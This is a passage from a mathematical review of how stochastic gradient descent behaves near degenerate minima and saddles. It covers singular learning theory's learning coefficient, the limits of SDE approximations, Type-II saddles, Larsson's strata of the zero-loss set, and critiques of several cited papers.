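The separation of fast and slow motion breaks down at y ≈ σ√(η/B), which is 0.01 here and close to the spread of x. The theorems on trace drift that assume constant Hessian rank do not apply at the origin, where the two lines cross and the rank drops from 1 to 0. Shalova and colleagues also need a positive lower bound on the nonzero curvatures. The only nonzero curvature on x = 0 is y⁴, which approaches 0 at the origin, so their theorem covers only stretches of the line that stay a fixed distance from the origin.

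An exact identity helps where these theorems do not apply. Let r be the residual in one step, including the label error. The step changes x to x − ηry² and y to y − 2ηrxy. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (2x² − y²) = (1 − 2η²r²y²) × old (2x² − y²).

Label noise therefore shrinks this difference, which noiseless descent conserves. The difference approaches zero but never changes sign as long as the steps are small, so a run that starts with y² > 2x² cannot cross to the region around the line y = 0. With the same uniform starting points as before, this applies to the 35 percent of runs that end on x = 0 without noise.

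In continuous time, these runs all tend to the origin. Since y² is at least as large as |2x² − y²|, this difference keeps shrinking to zero, so each run can only approach a point where y² = 2x². On that boundary the output is 2x³, so the calculation for k = 3 applies and x and y also tend to zero. Label noise leads these runs from λ = 1/2 toward λ = 1/4, but they never reach the more degenerate point.

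The other 65 percent of runs approach the line y = 0, where label noise makes y collapse exponentially. The trace is zero along the whole line, so trace drift alone would not predict this collapse. The noise in x is proportional to y², so it vanishes as y shrinks, and x stops close to the value it had when y became small. x does not drift toward the origin, which agrees with λ being the same everywhere on the line.

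### Experiments on degenerate landscapes

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested models close to the running example. The output is Q(w₁, w₂) times a Gaussian input, and the targets are pure noise of variance 1. In one model,

Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁.

Near the line w₁ = 0 and away from the origin, this is approximately w₁w₂², as in the running example. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on the line and 1/3 at the origin. Runs drifted along the line toward the origin and slowed substantially as they approached it, as the y³ law predicts. They had not reached it after 5,000 steps.

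In a second model, with Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², the runs stayed spread out along the line w₁ = 0. The calculation for k = 2 explains why: noise drives w₁ toward zero, and the noise along the line shrinks with it. Corlouer and Macé see this as a departure from the posterior, which concentrates at the origin. But the learning coefficient λ is 1/4 both at the origin and elsewhere on the line. In polar coordinates the loss is proportional to r⁸cos⁴θ, and the radius and the angle each give an exponent of 1/4, so only the multiplicity rises at the origin, from 1 to 2. The posterior therefore favors the origin by a factor of order log n. The experiment shows that SGD is insensitive to multiplicity here, but it doesn't show that SGD is insensitive to λ, because λ is the same all along the line.

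Their one-dimensional experiments conflict more clearly with λ. For the loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, the learning coefficient is 1/6 at w₀ and 1/4 at −w₀. None of the runs that started near −w₀, the less degenerate minimum, crossed the barrier during the simulation.

Runs did escape when the less degenerate minimum was quadratic, with loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴. At a learning rate of 0.01 and w₀ = 1.8, almost all of 10,000 runs reached the more degenerate minimum within 500 steps. However, the large step size may explain these escapes better than gradient noise does. The curvature at the quadratic minimum is about 336, so the product of learning rate and curvature is about 3.4. Gradient descent is unstable at a minimum when this product exceeds 2, even without noise. Batch size also affected the escape rate much less than learning rate and curvature did.

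## When continuous-time equations describe SGD near singular points

An SDE would not predict the step-size instability in Corlouer and Macé's last experiment, because in continuous time positive curvature always pulls the parameters inward, however large it is. Chen and colleagues derive their conditions for collapse from an SDE, and Mori and colleagues use one for their escape rates, so these results apply to SGD only where the SDE describes it well.

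### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, prove the theorem that usually justifies the SDE. Let θ(k) be SGD's position after k steps, and let X(t) follow the SDE with drift −∇L and noise √(ηΣ) dW from the same starting point. Take any sufficiently smooth function g that grows no faster than a polynomial. For every time T there is a constant C, independent of η, such that

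|E g(θ(k)) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ Cη for all k up to T/η,

where E denotes the average over runs. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth enough and that the gradients of single examples change at a bounded rate as the parameters move.

This is a weak approximation, meaning it matches averages over many runs rather than individual paths, so the noise in a single step doesn't have to be Gaussian.

The guarantee is too weak to show that an SDE captures the effect of noise on averages. Over T/η steps, noise changes the average of g only by an amount of order η, which is also the size of the permitted error. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) points out that the simplest model meeting the definition is therefore continuous-time gradient descent with no noise. Li and colleagues also prove a sharper version that does show the SDE captures the effect of noise, with drift −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²)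 and error at most Cη².

### Long times, rank drops and rare batches

Both versions cover about 1/η steps, whereas drift along the zero-loss set takes about 1/η² steps. At η = 0.01, T = 1 corresponds to 100 steps, and a million steps require T = 10,000. The constant C depends on T, and Li and colleagues do not estimate how fast it grows with T. The SDE conditions for collapse still have this problem, but the theorems on label noise drift avoid it because they treat SGD's discrete steps directly.

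Collapse is also hard to detect from averages of smooth functions, because a smooth function has nearly the same value at distance 10⁻³ from an invariant set as at distance 10⁻⁹. The logarithm of the distance differs clearly between the two, but it tends to −∞ at the set, so the theorem does not allow it as a test function.

The proof needs smooth coefficients, but √Σ can lose smoothness where Σ drops rank. For example, if the noise variance is θ², its square root is |θ|, which has a kink at zero. Li and colleagues smooth each coefficient by averaging it over a small ball, then shrink the ball to a point. This works because √Σ still changes at a bounded rate, so the theorem holds even where Σ drops rank.

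However, the kink does affect how runs relate to each other. Suppose two runs start at θ and −θ and use the same batches. Under SGD they remain mirror images. In the SDE with noise |θ| dW, the same dW pushes both runs in the same direction, so one approaches zero while the other moves away. Each run still has the right distribution, but their joint distribution is wrong. *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proposes an equation with smoother coefficients that also matches the joint statistics of several runs.

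Rare batches are a more serious problem, because the SDE uses only the mean and covariance of the noise. In the earlier example of two nearly parallel ReLU neurons, only about one input in three million pushed them apart. An SDE would replace that rare push with a tiny random force at every step.

Noise is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than u falls only like a power u^(−α). If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so Σ doesn't exist. Rare errors can matter even when α is above 2. An error of size 1/η moves a parameter by about 1 in a single step, which may be enough to leave a basin, and such an error occurs about once in η^(−α) steps. With η = 0.01 and α = 3, that is once in a million steps. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 theorem by Wang and coauthors that SGD jumps between minima on this time scale. With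 Gaussian noise, the escape time would grow exponentially as η shrinks. On a finite dataset, though, the gradients at any point are bounded, so a power law can hold only up to the largest of them.

### Type-II saddles

*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the discrete steps of SGD near a critical point instead of using the SDE. It uses "saddle" for any critical point that is not a local minimum. At a Type-I saddle, gradient noise pushes SGD off the point. At a Type-II saddle, every example's gradient is zero in all directions of zero or negative curvature, so there is no noise in the directions in which SGD could escape.

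A single ReLU neuron can have both types of saddle. Let its output be u·φ(w·x), with u = 0. The gradient for w is then zero on every example. If w is nonzero, the gradient for u can differ between examples but average to zero, which makes the point a Type-I saddle. If w is also zero, the neuron is dead and the saddle is of Type II. In simulations, SGD began to leave Type-I saddles immediately but left Type-II saddles only after a long delay.

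Ziyin and colleagues prove that if a network's activation function is smooth and zero at zero, the point where all weights and biases are zero is either a local minimum or a Type-II saddle. When it is a saddle, networks with small initial weights start close to it.

### The exact condition in one dimension

Let x be the displacement from a Type-II saddle along a single escape direction, and let h be the curvature on the current batch. Close to the saddle, one step gives

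x(t+1) = (1 − ηh) x(t).

Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum:

log|x(t)| = log|x(0)| + log|1 − ηh₁| + … + log|1 − ηhₜ|.

The batches are independent, so by the law of large numbers the sum is close to t times its average term. The displacement therefore tends to zero in probability if and only if

E log|1 − ηh| < 0.

The left side is the Lyapunov exponent for one direction. The condition doesn't require a small learning rate or any assumption about the shape of the noise, but it does assume that SGD stays close enough to the saddle for the linear approximation to hold.

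A common alternative is mean-square stability, which requires the average of x² to shrink. One step multiplies that average by

E(1 − ηh)² = (1 − ηE[h])² + η² Var(h).

In an escape direction E[h] is negative, so the first term exceeds 1 and the average grows at every learning rate, and noise makes it grow faster. The few runs that end up far away carry so much weight in the average that this criterion can never detect collapse onto a saddle. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the average of |x|^p fails in the same way for any p ≥ 1.

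With several escape directions, each step multiplies the displacement by a random matrix I − ηH_batch. The Furstenberg–Kesten theorem, a law of large numbers for such products, shows that the typical growth rate of the log distance converges to a constant, called the largest Lyapunov exponent. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the linearized dynamics collapse from every starting displacement if this exponent is negative, but not if it is positive. They computed it for a two-dimensional saddle with average curvatures of 0.1 and −0.1 and random variation between batches. The exponent was positive at small and large learning rates and negative at intermediate ones.

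A sufficient condition for collapse is that the largest factor by which I − ηH_batch can stretch a vector has a negative average log. Ziyin and colleagues state this condition using the largest curvature of each batch, which appears to be a slip, because the smallest curvature gives the largest stretch when all the factors are positive.

### An example with two curvatures

Suppose the curvature on a batch is 4 or −5 with equal probability. The average is −0.5, so gradient descent without noise moves away from the saddle. The exact condition for collapse is

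|(1 − 4η)(1 + 5η)| < 1.

The product equals 1 + η − 20η². It is below 1 when η > 0.05, and above −1 when η < (1 + √161)/40 ≈ 0.342. SGD therefore collapses onto the saddle for learning rates between 0.05 and 0.342.

In the SDE, x follows geometric Brownian motion and collapses when E[h] + (η/2)Var(h) > 0. The variance here is 20.25, so the SDE predicts collapse for every η above 0.0494. The corrected drift in the sharper theorem replaces the variance with the average of h², 20.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.0488. Both equations give the onset to within a few percent, but neither predicts an upper limit on the values of η that cause collapse.

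| η | Factors for h = 4 and h = −5 | Average change in log distance per step, exact | Same, standard SDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.88 and 1.15 | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 1.5 | −0.053 | −0.051 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 and 2 | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0 and 2.25 | −∞ | −0.51 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 and 2.5 | −0.35 | −0.76 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 and 3 | +0.29 | −1.42 |

At η = 0.25, the first batch with curvature 4 puts SGD exactly on the saddle. At larger η, such a batch makes SGD overshoot to the other side. If η is much larger, SGD overshoots so far that the batch's pull toward the saddle no longer compensates for the other batches. The SDE cannot reproduce this because geometric Brownian motion never crosses zero.

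The row for η = 0.1 uses the same factors as the earlier example of a distance that grows on average but shrinks in a typical run. The mean square grows by 30.5 percent per step. The SDE works well here, even for the probability of escape. In the linearized dynamics, a run that starts at distance r/100 reaches distance r with probability at most (1/100)^κ, where κ is the positive solution of E|1 − ηh|^κ = 1. Here κ ≈ 0.506, so the probability is at most 10 percent. The SDE's exponent, 1 − 2μ/s², is also 0.506.

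Rare batches can make the SDE predict the wrong direction of motion. Suppose 99 percent of batches reduce the distance by 1 percent and the remaining 1 percent multiply it by 10. The exact average change in the log distance is +0.013 per step, so SGD escapes. The SDE gives −0.32 and predicts rapid collapse. The approximation a − a²/2 for log(1 + a) fails for the tenfold increase, where a = 9, giving −31.5 instead of +2.3.

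### Four outcomes near initialization

Ziyin and colleagues apply the exact condition to a neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight u, both close to zero. If χ is the average of input times target in a batch, the batch loss is −χuw plus a constant. Each SGD step multiplies w + u by 1 + ηχ and w − u by 1 − ηχ, so the sum and difference again evolve separately.

Suppose χ is 1 or −0.8 with equal probability. Its average is 0.1, so the correct solution has weights of the same sign. Solving the two conditions gives all four outcomes in the paper's phase diagram.

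| Learning rate | w + u | w − u | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | grows | tends to 0 | learns the correct sign |
| 0.25 to 1.46 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | collapses |
| 1.46 to 1.71 | tends to 0 | grows | learns the wrong sign |
| Above 1.71 | grows | grows | unstable |

For random datasets of 100 examples, the boundaries between these phases were partly fractal. The wrong-sign phase seemed to disappear as the dataset grew. The most robust part of the diagram was the boundary at low learning rates, where collapse begins. It was smooth and looked nearly the same for different datasets and dataset sizes. The SDE predicts this boundary well in the example above.

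### Experiments on saddles

Judging stability by mean squares can wrongly predict where SGD goes. Ziyin and colleagues trained a single neuron with a smooth activation function on 100 noisy points. The loss had a sharp minimum A with largest curvature 7.7, a flatter minimum B with largest curvature 3.0, and a saddle C at the origin. A generalized best, C slightly worse and B much worse. Mean-square stability predicts that SGD started at A will move to B as the learning rate increases. In the experiment it moved to C, as the exact condition predicts. SGD started at B also moved to C, and at still higher learning rates it diverged. In this network, then, noise did not drive SGD toward the flatter minimum or toward lower loss.

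They also trained a regression model with 200 coefficients of the form uw and a penalty under which the best solution had half its coefficients at zero. SGD found this solution at a small learning rate but set more coefficients to zero at a large one. A point where u = w = 0 for a coefficient that should be nonzero is a Type-II saddle. The penalty alone cannot explain the extra zeros, because the best penalized solution does not have them.

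In two-layer linear and tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer, the weight matrix lost rank at learning rates and noise levels close to those the theory predicts when each direction is treated as a separate one-dimensional problem. With Adam, the matrix lost rank in similar ranges.

The largest test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without momentum, for 100,000 steps with batches of 32. Random wrong labels produced a clear boundary between networks with high-rank and low-rank representations, whether the labels changed at every step or stayed fixed. With strong noise, test accuracy was best near this boundary. Larger batches helped networks escape the low-rank state, as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues had found only an irregular effect of batch size, but they trained with momentum and counted independent neurons, which is not quite the same as measuring rank, because rank can also fall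 without any neurons merging.

### Sticking near flat points

SGD can stay near a critical point for a long time even if the noise there does not vanish. Dudukalov and colleagues analyze a single parameter with noise that does not depend on its position. Suppose the first K derivatives of the loss are zero at a critical point and the next one is not. A simple balance gives the time that SGD spends nearby. After N steps, noise has moved the parameter by about η√N, while at distance δ the gradient has moved it by about ηNδ^K. The gradient takes over when both equal δ, which gives

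δ ≈ η^(1/(K+1)) and N ≈ η^(−2K/(K+1)).

Their theorem confirms that SGD stays within about this distance for about this many steps, up to factors that vary slowly with η. If the noise has infinite variance and tail exponent α, the number of steps becomes η^(−αK/(K−1+α)). The table shows the orders of magnitude for η = 0.01.

| Vanishing derivatives K | Steps, finite variance | Steps, heavy tails with α = 1.5 |
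|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 460 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 370 |
| 5 | 2,200 | 530 |

For every K above 1, these times are longer than the order-1/η times that the weak-approximation theorem covers, so Dudukalov and colleagues work with the discrete steps.

This delay is also related to the learning coefficient λ. For saddles, Levine suggests counting all parameters whose loss is within ε of the critical value on either side, which gives λ = 1/(K+1) at such a point. With finite variance, SGD thus stays within η^λ of the point for about η^(−2(1−λ)) steps, which is longer for lower λ. This agrees with the ranking by λ, but only for a delay in one dimension under noise of constant strength. At a Type-II saddle, as in the double well, SGD can stay forever even though the point is nondegenerate.

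### Diffusion with missing directions

Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, keep the SDE but allow the noise covariance Σ to be singular. With n training examples, Σ has rank at most n − 1, so a network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples has no gradient noise in at least 950,001 independent directions at any point.

They prove that the SDE has at least one steady state if √Σ is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, and if the loss confines the parameters strongly enough. The steady state need not have a density. Near a quadratic minimum with constant noise, for example, it can be spread out in the noisy directions and concentrated at a single value in the others. The existence of a steady state does not determine where SGD goes. In the double well, a point mass at θ = 0 is a steady state at every learning rate, even those at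 which runs move away from zero.

One upper bound on the average time SGD takes to leave a region grows exponentially with B/η. The bound requires only that the noise stay above some positive level in one fixed direction throughout the region. Minibatch noise alone never meets this condition in a region that contains an exact fit. Even where the condition holds, SGD may leave the region while staying on an invariant set.

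### How well SDEs do in tests

SDEs often track real optimizers better than these theorems guarantee. One way to test this is to divide the learning rate by a factor ℓ and increase the gradient noise so that the SDE stays the same. Setting ℓ = 1 gives ordinary training, and the simulation approaches the SDE as ℓ grows. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) reports that in practice a small ℓ is enough for the simulation to converge, and extends the method to Adam and similar optimizers.

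In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) study private training, which limits the length of each example's gradient and then adds Gaussian noise. They model the noise in single-example gradients as heavy-tailed, but the length limit keeps the variance of each step finite. Their SDEs closely tracked the discrete steps on quadratic and quartic losses at the learning rates they used, and correctly predicted how the final loss of text classifiers depends on the required level of privacy. However, the added noise is equally strong in every direction and never vanishes, so these results do not test the SDEs near invariant sets.

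Where noise does vanish, an SDE must reproduce the shape of the noise to behave like SGD. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (2020) gives a one-parameter regression example in which the noise is proportional to the parameter. An SDE with this noise settles down as SGD does, while one with constant noise keeps fluctuating. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) also argues for matching the noise's shape, especially on a finite dataset, where the noise is strongly degenerate.

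Even with the right noise, the SDE's error depends on ηh, not just on η. For a quadratic minimum of curvature h, the exact result of Liu and colleagues shows that the SDE underestimates the variance by about 5 percent at ηh = 0.1 and by a factor of 20 at ηh = 1.9.

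## Attempts to derive a preference for low learning coefficients from noisy training

In online debates about singular learning theory, critics have objected that nobody has identified a mechanism that would draw SGD toward singular points, such as places where the zero-loss set crosses itself. They can see why noise would favor broad basins, but a crossing is a single point on a set of equally good solutions, and SGD doesn't compute the integral that makes the posterior favor it.

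Levine accepts that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but thinks SGD is closer to Bayesian learning than it appears, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. Their derivation explains the form of a single step, but doesn't show which exact fit to the data a long training run ends at.

An informal answer to the objection uses a random walker on the zero-loss set. Suppose the set consists of two loops of N points each that share one point, the crossing. The crossing has four neighbors and every other point has two. In the long run the walker visits points in proportion to their number of neighbors, so it is at the crossing twice as often as at any other point. But it spends only 1/N of its time there, and this fraction vanishes as the points get closer together. A walker that never leaves the set therefore has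 no real preference for the crossing. The answer works better if the walker can also step slightly off the set, because then the width of the low-loss region affects where it goes.

### Strata of the zero-loss set

Larsson turns this picture into mathematics for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with isotropic noise in continuous time. With T for the temperature, the equation is

dθ = −(1/T) ∇L dt + √2 dW.

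For SGD with isotropic noise of variance s², T is ηs²/2 as before, and one unit of time corresponds to 2/(η²s²) steps. In these units, the noise has constant strength and the gradient term grows as T falls. When T is small, a run that starts on the zero-loss set therefore stays close to it, and Larsson asks how the run moves along the set as T approaches zero.

He groups the points of the zero-loss set into strata, each containing all points with the same learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m. A stratum is deeper if its λ is lower or, at equal λ, if its m is larger. Any bounded region contains only finitely many strata. The running example has two strata. The line y = 0, including the origin, has λ = 1/4, and the line x = 0 without the origin has λ = 1/2. For L = ½x²y², the origin forms its own stratum because m is 2 there, and the rest of the two axes forms the other.

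Points on the edge of a stratum but not in it always lie in a deeper stratum, so if the limiting motion leaves its stratum through the edge, it enters a more singular region.

Larsson finds the motion within a stratum by using the Dirichlet form of the process, which determines how the process moves. For any smooth function f, this form is the integral of |∇f|² exp(−L/T) over parameter space. He proves that the form, multiplied by T^(−λ) (log 1/T)^(1−m), converges to an integral of |∇f|² over the stratum alone, where λ and m are the same as in the free energy. The proof covers functions f that vanish near all deeper strata and whose gradients point along the stratum.

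The limiting integral has a weight that varies from point to point and measures how wide the low-loss region is there. A process with weight ρ drifts in the direction in which log ρ increases, so the motion tends toward wider places. In simple cases such as the running example, the weight on a stratum with learning coefficient λ, at distance r from a crossing with a set of learning coefficient λ′, is proportional to

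r^(−λ/λ′), which gives a drift of −(λ/λ′)/r.

The pull toward the crossing grows without limit as r shrinks. If λ′ is lower than λ, the exponent is below −1, so the total weight near the crossing is infinite. Larsson takes this as a sign that the deeper stratum traps the process.

### The pull on the running example

Larsson works out the loss x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂) for any positive integers k₁ and k₂, and the running example is the case k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2, up to a factor of ½. Start on the line x = 0 with y ≠ 0. For fixed y the loss is ½y⁴x², so the noise gives x a variance of T/y⁴ and the loss averages T/2, whatever the value of y. This is the mean excess loss of λT from before. The gradient along y is 2x²y³, which equals 4L/y. Its average is 2T/y, and dividing by T gives

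dy = −(2/y) dt + √2 dW.

The temperature has canceled. On the other line, y = 0, the loss averages T/4 and the gradient along x is xy⁴, or 2L/x. The same steps give

dx = −(1/(2x)) dt + √2 dW.

Both are Bessel processes, a family that includes the distance of a random walker from the origin in a given number of dimensions. The drift formula also works for fractional or negative dimensions. Here the dimension is −1 for y and ½ for x.

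The two processes differ in how the square of the position changes on average. For y² the average rate is 2y·(−2/y) + 2 = −2, where the added 2 comes from the noise, so y reaches zero after an average time of y₀²/2 from a starting value y₀. For x² the average rate is 2x·(−1/(2x)) + 2 = +1. The process for x also reaches the origin, but the pull there is too weak to hold it, and it moves on to either side.

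A run that starts on x = 0 therefore reaches the origin in finite time and then cannot leave the line y = 0, where λ is 1/4. With s = 0.1 and η = 0.01, which give T = 0.00005, a run from y = 1 takes a million steps on average to reach the origin, and half the runs reach it within about 420,000.

The strength of the pull doesn't depend on the units of the weights. Measuring x in different units changes the width of the low-loss region by the same factor at every y, so the drift remains −2/y.

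Label noise also pulls y toward zero on this line, but the pull shrinks like y³. The table compares the average movement toward the origin per step for η = 0.01, a batch size of 1, and s = σ = 0.1.

| y | Isotropic noise | Label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.00000013 |
| 0.25 | 0.000004 | 0.000000016 |

The pulls are equal at y = 1 and differ by a factor of 256 at y = 0.25. They differ because x fluctuates more under isotropic noise where the valley is wider, but not under label noise. On the line y = 0, label noise leaves x in place, while isotropic noise keeps it moving, and it spends more time near the origin. If reflecting walls keep x between −1 and 1, x spends 10 percent of its time within 0.01 of the origin, compared with 1 percent for a uniform distribution. λ and m are constant along the line, so this concentration comes from the constant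 c in the volume law.

### Traps at a finite temperature

These results hold in the limit of zero temperature. At finite T, the derivation requires x to settle faster than y changes, which it does only when |y| is above about T^(1/6). At T = 0.00005 this threshold is about 0.2, so the reduction to a single line fails long before y reaches zero. Lowering T by a factor of a million would shrink the region where it fails only tenfold.

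The process can also leave the trap. If reflecting walls confine it to the square from −1 to 1, integrating exp(−L/T) shows how much time it spends on the outer half of the less degenerate line, where |y| > 0.5. For L = ½x²y², by comparison, the origin differs from the rest of the two axes only in its multiplicity. The drift along each axis is then −1/r, and every run eventually reaches the origin, although the average time to reach it is infinite.

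| Loss | Region | Share of time at T = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Share at T = 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x²y⁴ | \|y\| > 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| ½x²y² | \|x\| > 0.5 or \|y\| > 0.5 | 25% | 14% |

The share falls as a power of T, here T^(1/4), when λ differs, but only as 1/log(1/T) when the difference is in m. In the second case, a process at a realistic temperature would often be far from the point selected as T → 0.

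In the second model in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, only m rises at the origin. The width of the low-loss region around the model's line of exact fits is proportional to 1/r, so Larsson's analysis predicts a drift of −1/r and a trap at the origin, but the SGD runs stayed spread out along the line.

### How far the result answers the objection

Larsson's result provides the missing mechanism for isotropic noise. It may therefore help explain where parameters end up under stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a training and sampling method that adds such noise on purpose. For SGD the result is only suggestive. Larsson's method doesn't extend to noise with covariance equal to the Hessian, which he singles out as a case of particular interest and which is the form label noise takes when the model fits the training data exactly.

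*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* compared real SGD with simulations that used either isotropic or parameter-dependent noise. The simulations with parameter-dependent noise matched SGD more closely, both while the network was learning and at the end of training. In the paper's model, the noise along each mode peaks shortly before the network has fully learned that mode and then decays to zero.

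A small amount of noise in flat directions would change the picture. Ignashin and colleagues assume that the variance along a direction of curvature h is γ(h + ε), with a small constant ε. On the line x = 0 of the running example, h is y⁴ across the line, and repeating the averaging gives a mean movement of

Δy = −η²γ (y³ + ε/y) per step.

The y³ term is the fading pull of label noise, and the ε/y term is Larsson's exploding pull at reduced strength. They are equal at y = ε^(1/4), or about 0.18 for ε = 0.001. Closer to the origin, the exploding pull is stronger. Whether SGD behaves as Larsson describes therefore depends on how much noise remains in nearly flat directions, where measurements of gradient noise are least informative.

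Even for isotropic noise, Larsson doesn't prove that the process itself converges to the motion he describes. His theorem concerns the Dirichlet forms on each stratum separately, and he leaves open how to join the motions on different strata into one process. The argument for trapping is also heuristic outside simple examples. He expects the weight near a deeper stratum to be infinite in general, but says it isn't clear how to prove this.

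The theorem's strata are defined by the training loss, whereas Watanabe's λ, which is linked to generalization, is defined by the population loss. A run could therefore settle in the deepest stratum of the training loss without reaching parameters with a low λ. The theorem also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Weight decay is easier to include, since it only multiplies the weight on each stratum by a Gaussian factor and adds a pull toward smaller parameters.

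The theorem compares points of equal loss. Larsson notes that it also applies to a connected set of local minimizers, but he leaves open the question of motion among near-minimizers. The theorem therefore does not establish how much extra loss training would incur to reach a lower λ.

### Solutions separated by a barrier

Larsson's process ends in the deepest stratum it can reach by moving continuously through the zero-loss set. If an even more singular solution lies on a separate piece of the set, the process has to cross a barrier to reach it. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long this takes, again for isotropic noise and an analytic loss. Their motivation is AI safety. If separate pieces of the zero-loss set correspond to different learned behaviors, the crossing time is how long a behavior persists under further noisy training.

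They assume that the zero-loss set has exactly two connected pieces, that parameter space is periodic so that nothing escapes to infinity, and that every lowest path between the pieces passes through one ordinary saddle of height h. In d dimensions, the average time to leave the first piece is then

C T^(λ − d/2) (log 1/T)^(m−1) e^(h/T),

where λ and m belong to that piece and C is an explicit constant. The formula divides the Gibbs weight of the starting well, which contains T^λ, by a measure of how easily the process passes the saddle, which contains T^(d/2). A well with more low-loss volume holds the process longer, because the process spends more of its time away from the exit.

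If two wells have the same barrier, the process stays about 1/T times as long in the one whose λ is lower by one. At T = 1/n this factor is n, the same as the advantage in posterior weight. If m is 2 instead of 1, the time grows by a further factor of log(1/T). In Wang and Zhu's worked example, m is 2 because the curvature across a circle of minima vanishes at a single point.

For isotropic noise, λ affects how long a run stays in a well in the way the free energy predicts, but the barrier usually matters far more. In the earlier example with T = 1/50,000 and a barrier of 0.01, the barrier multiplies the time by about 10²¹⁷, whereas lowering λ by ten multiplies it by only 10⁴⁷. Wang and Zhu say that extending the formula to SGD requires controlling how SGD's noise depends on the parameters and how accurate the continuous-time approximation is over such long time scales.

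### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to link λ to SGD itself. They start from the observation that late in training, a network's weights move away from their starting point more slowly than a random walk would. After t steps, a random walk has typically moved a distance proportional to t^(1/2). For the weights they write

R(t) ~ t^(1/d_walk),

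where the walk dimension d_walk is 2 for an ordinary random walk and larger for slower movement. Water seeping through soil slows down in a similar way, because narrow channels and dead ends hold it up. In this analogy, the low-loss parameters are the pores of the soil.

Physicists have a formula for the walk dimension in such a medium. Suppose the volume of pores within distance R grows like R^f, and the volume that the particle has explored by time t grows like t^(d_s/2), where d_s is called the spectral dimension. If the particle fills the pores within its reach, the two volumes are equal. Solving for R gives a walk dimension of 2f/d_s. Hennick and De Baerdemacker put the learning coefficient λ in place of f and obtain

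d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

This substitution is doubtful because the exponent f describes how volume grows with distance, whereas λ describes how volume shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases. Larsson notes that one can read λ as half the codimension of the zero-loss set, meaning half the number of directions that lead off it. For f, one would need the number of directions along the set.

For example, a loss that is quadratic in one parameter and flat in nine others has λ = 1/2. Isotropic noise produces an ordinary random walk in the nine flat directions, so f and d_s are both 9 and the walk dimension is 2. The formula with λ gives a walk dimension of 1/9, which would mean that distance grows like t⁹. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also state that d_s can never exceed λ late in training, but here d_s is 18 times λ.

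They also calculate how long SGD takes to pass through a small degenerate region, assuming isotropic noise and no gradient. The time is proportional to the region's low-loss volume divided by a measure of how easily SGD can leave. This result resembles Wang and Zhu's formula but involves no barrier, and it also implies that SGD stays longer in regions with low λ.

### The tempered steady state

The main claim of Hennick and De Baerdemacker concerns the distribution in which SGD settles locally. If the noise in a region has the same strength D in every direction and at every point, the steady state is

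p(θ) ∝ exp(−L/D).

This is the tempered posterior that isotropic noise produces, with D as the temperature. Raising it to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. The porous medium enters only through the value of D, for which they use

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

The length ξ is the scale over which one averages the small-scale motion. The exponential form of the distribution follows from the assumption that D is a single number. It doesn't depend on the porous medium, as the paper acknowledges.

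But real gradient noise is not isotropic. Hennick and De Baerdemacker begin with noise proportional to the Hessian and argue that a scalar approximates it well late in training. They prove that the difference between the noise matrix and a multiple of the identity becomes arbitrarily small when the learning rate is small enough or the batch large enough. But the difference shrinks only because both matrices shrink to zero, while the ratio between the noise in any two directions stays the same.

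Suppose the noise matrix has k equal nonzero eigenvalues in d dimensions. Approximating it by the best multiple of the identity leaves a fraction 1 − k/d of its squared Frobenius norm unexplained. With a million parameters and 1,000 noisy directions, this fraction is 99.9 percent, so the approximation is hardly more accurate than replacing the noise with zero. It also adds noise to the 999,000 directions that had none.

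The steady state also requires D to be constant within the region, which the paper takes to mean that λ is constant there. The formula then describes how SGD runs are distributed among parameters with the same λ. Comparing regions with different λ would require knowing how often runs pass from one to the other, which a separate steady state for each region doesn't determine.

Whether D rises or falls with λ also depends on the scale ξ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker read their formula as implying that D is larger where λ is small, but this holds only for ξ above 1. If d_s is 1, raising λ from 2 to 4 lowers D from 1/4 to 1/64 at ξ = 2, but raises it from 4 to 64 at ξ = 0.5. Since ξ is a distance in parameter space, measuring all the weights in different units could reverse the effect.

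The paper lists further limits. The theory doesn't fully cover Adam, which can have several spectral dimensions during training. Label noise might keep probability flowing in circles, in which case SGD would have no equilibrium of this kind. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker restrict the result to "vanilla SGD" and qualify the steady state with "if it exists".

### Tests on language and vision models

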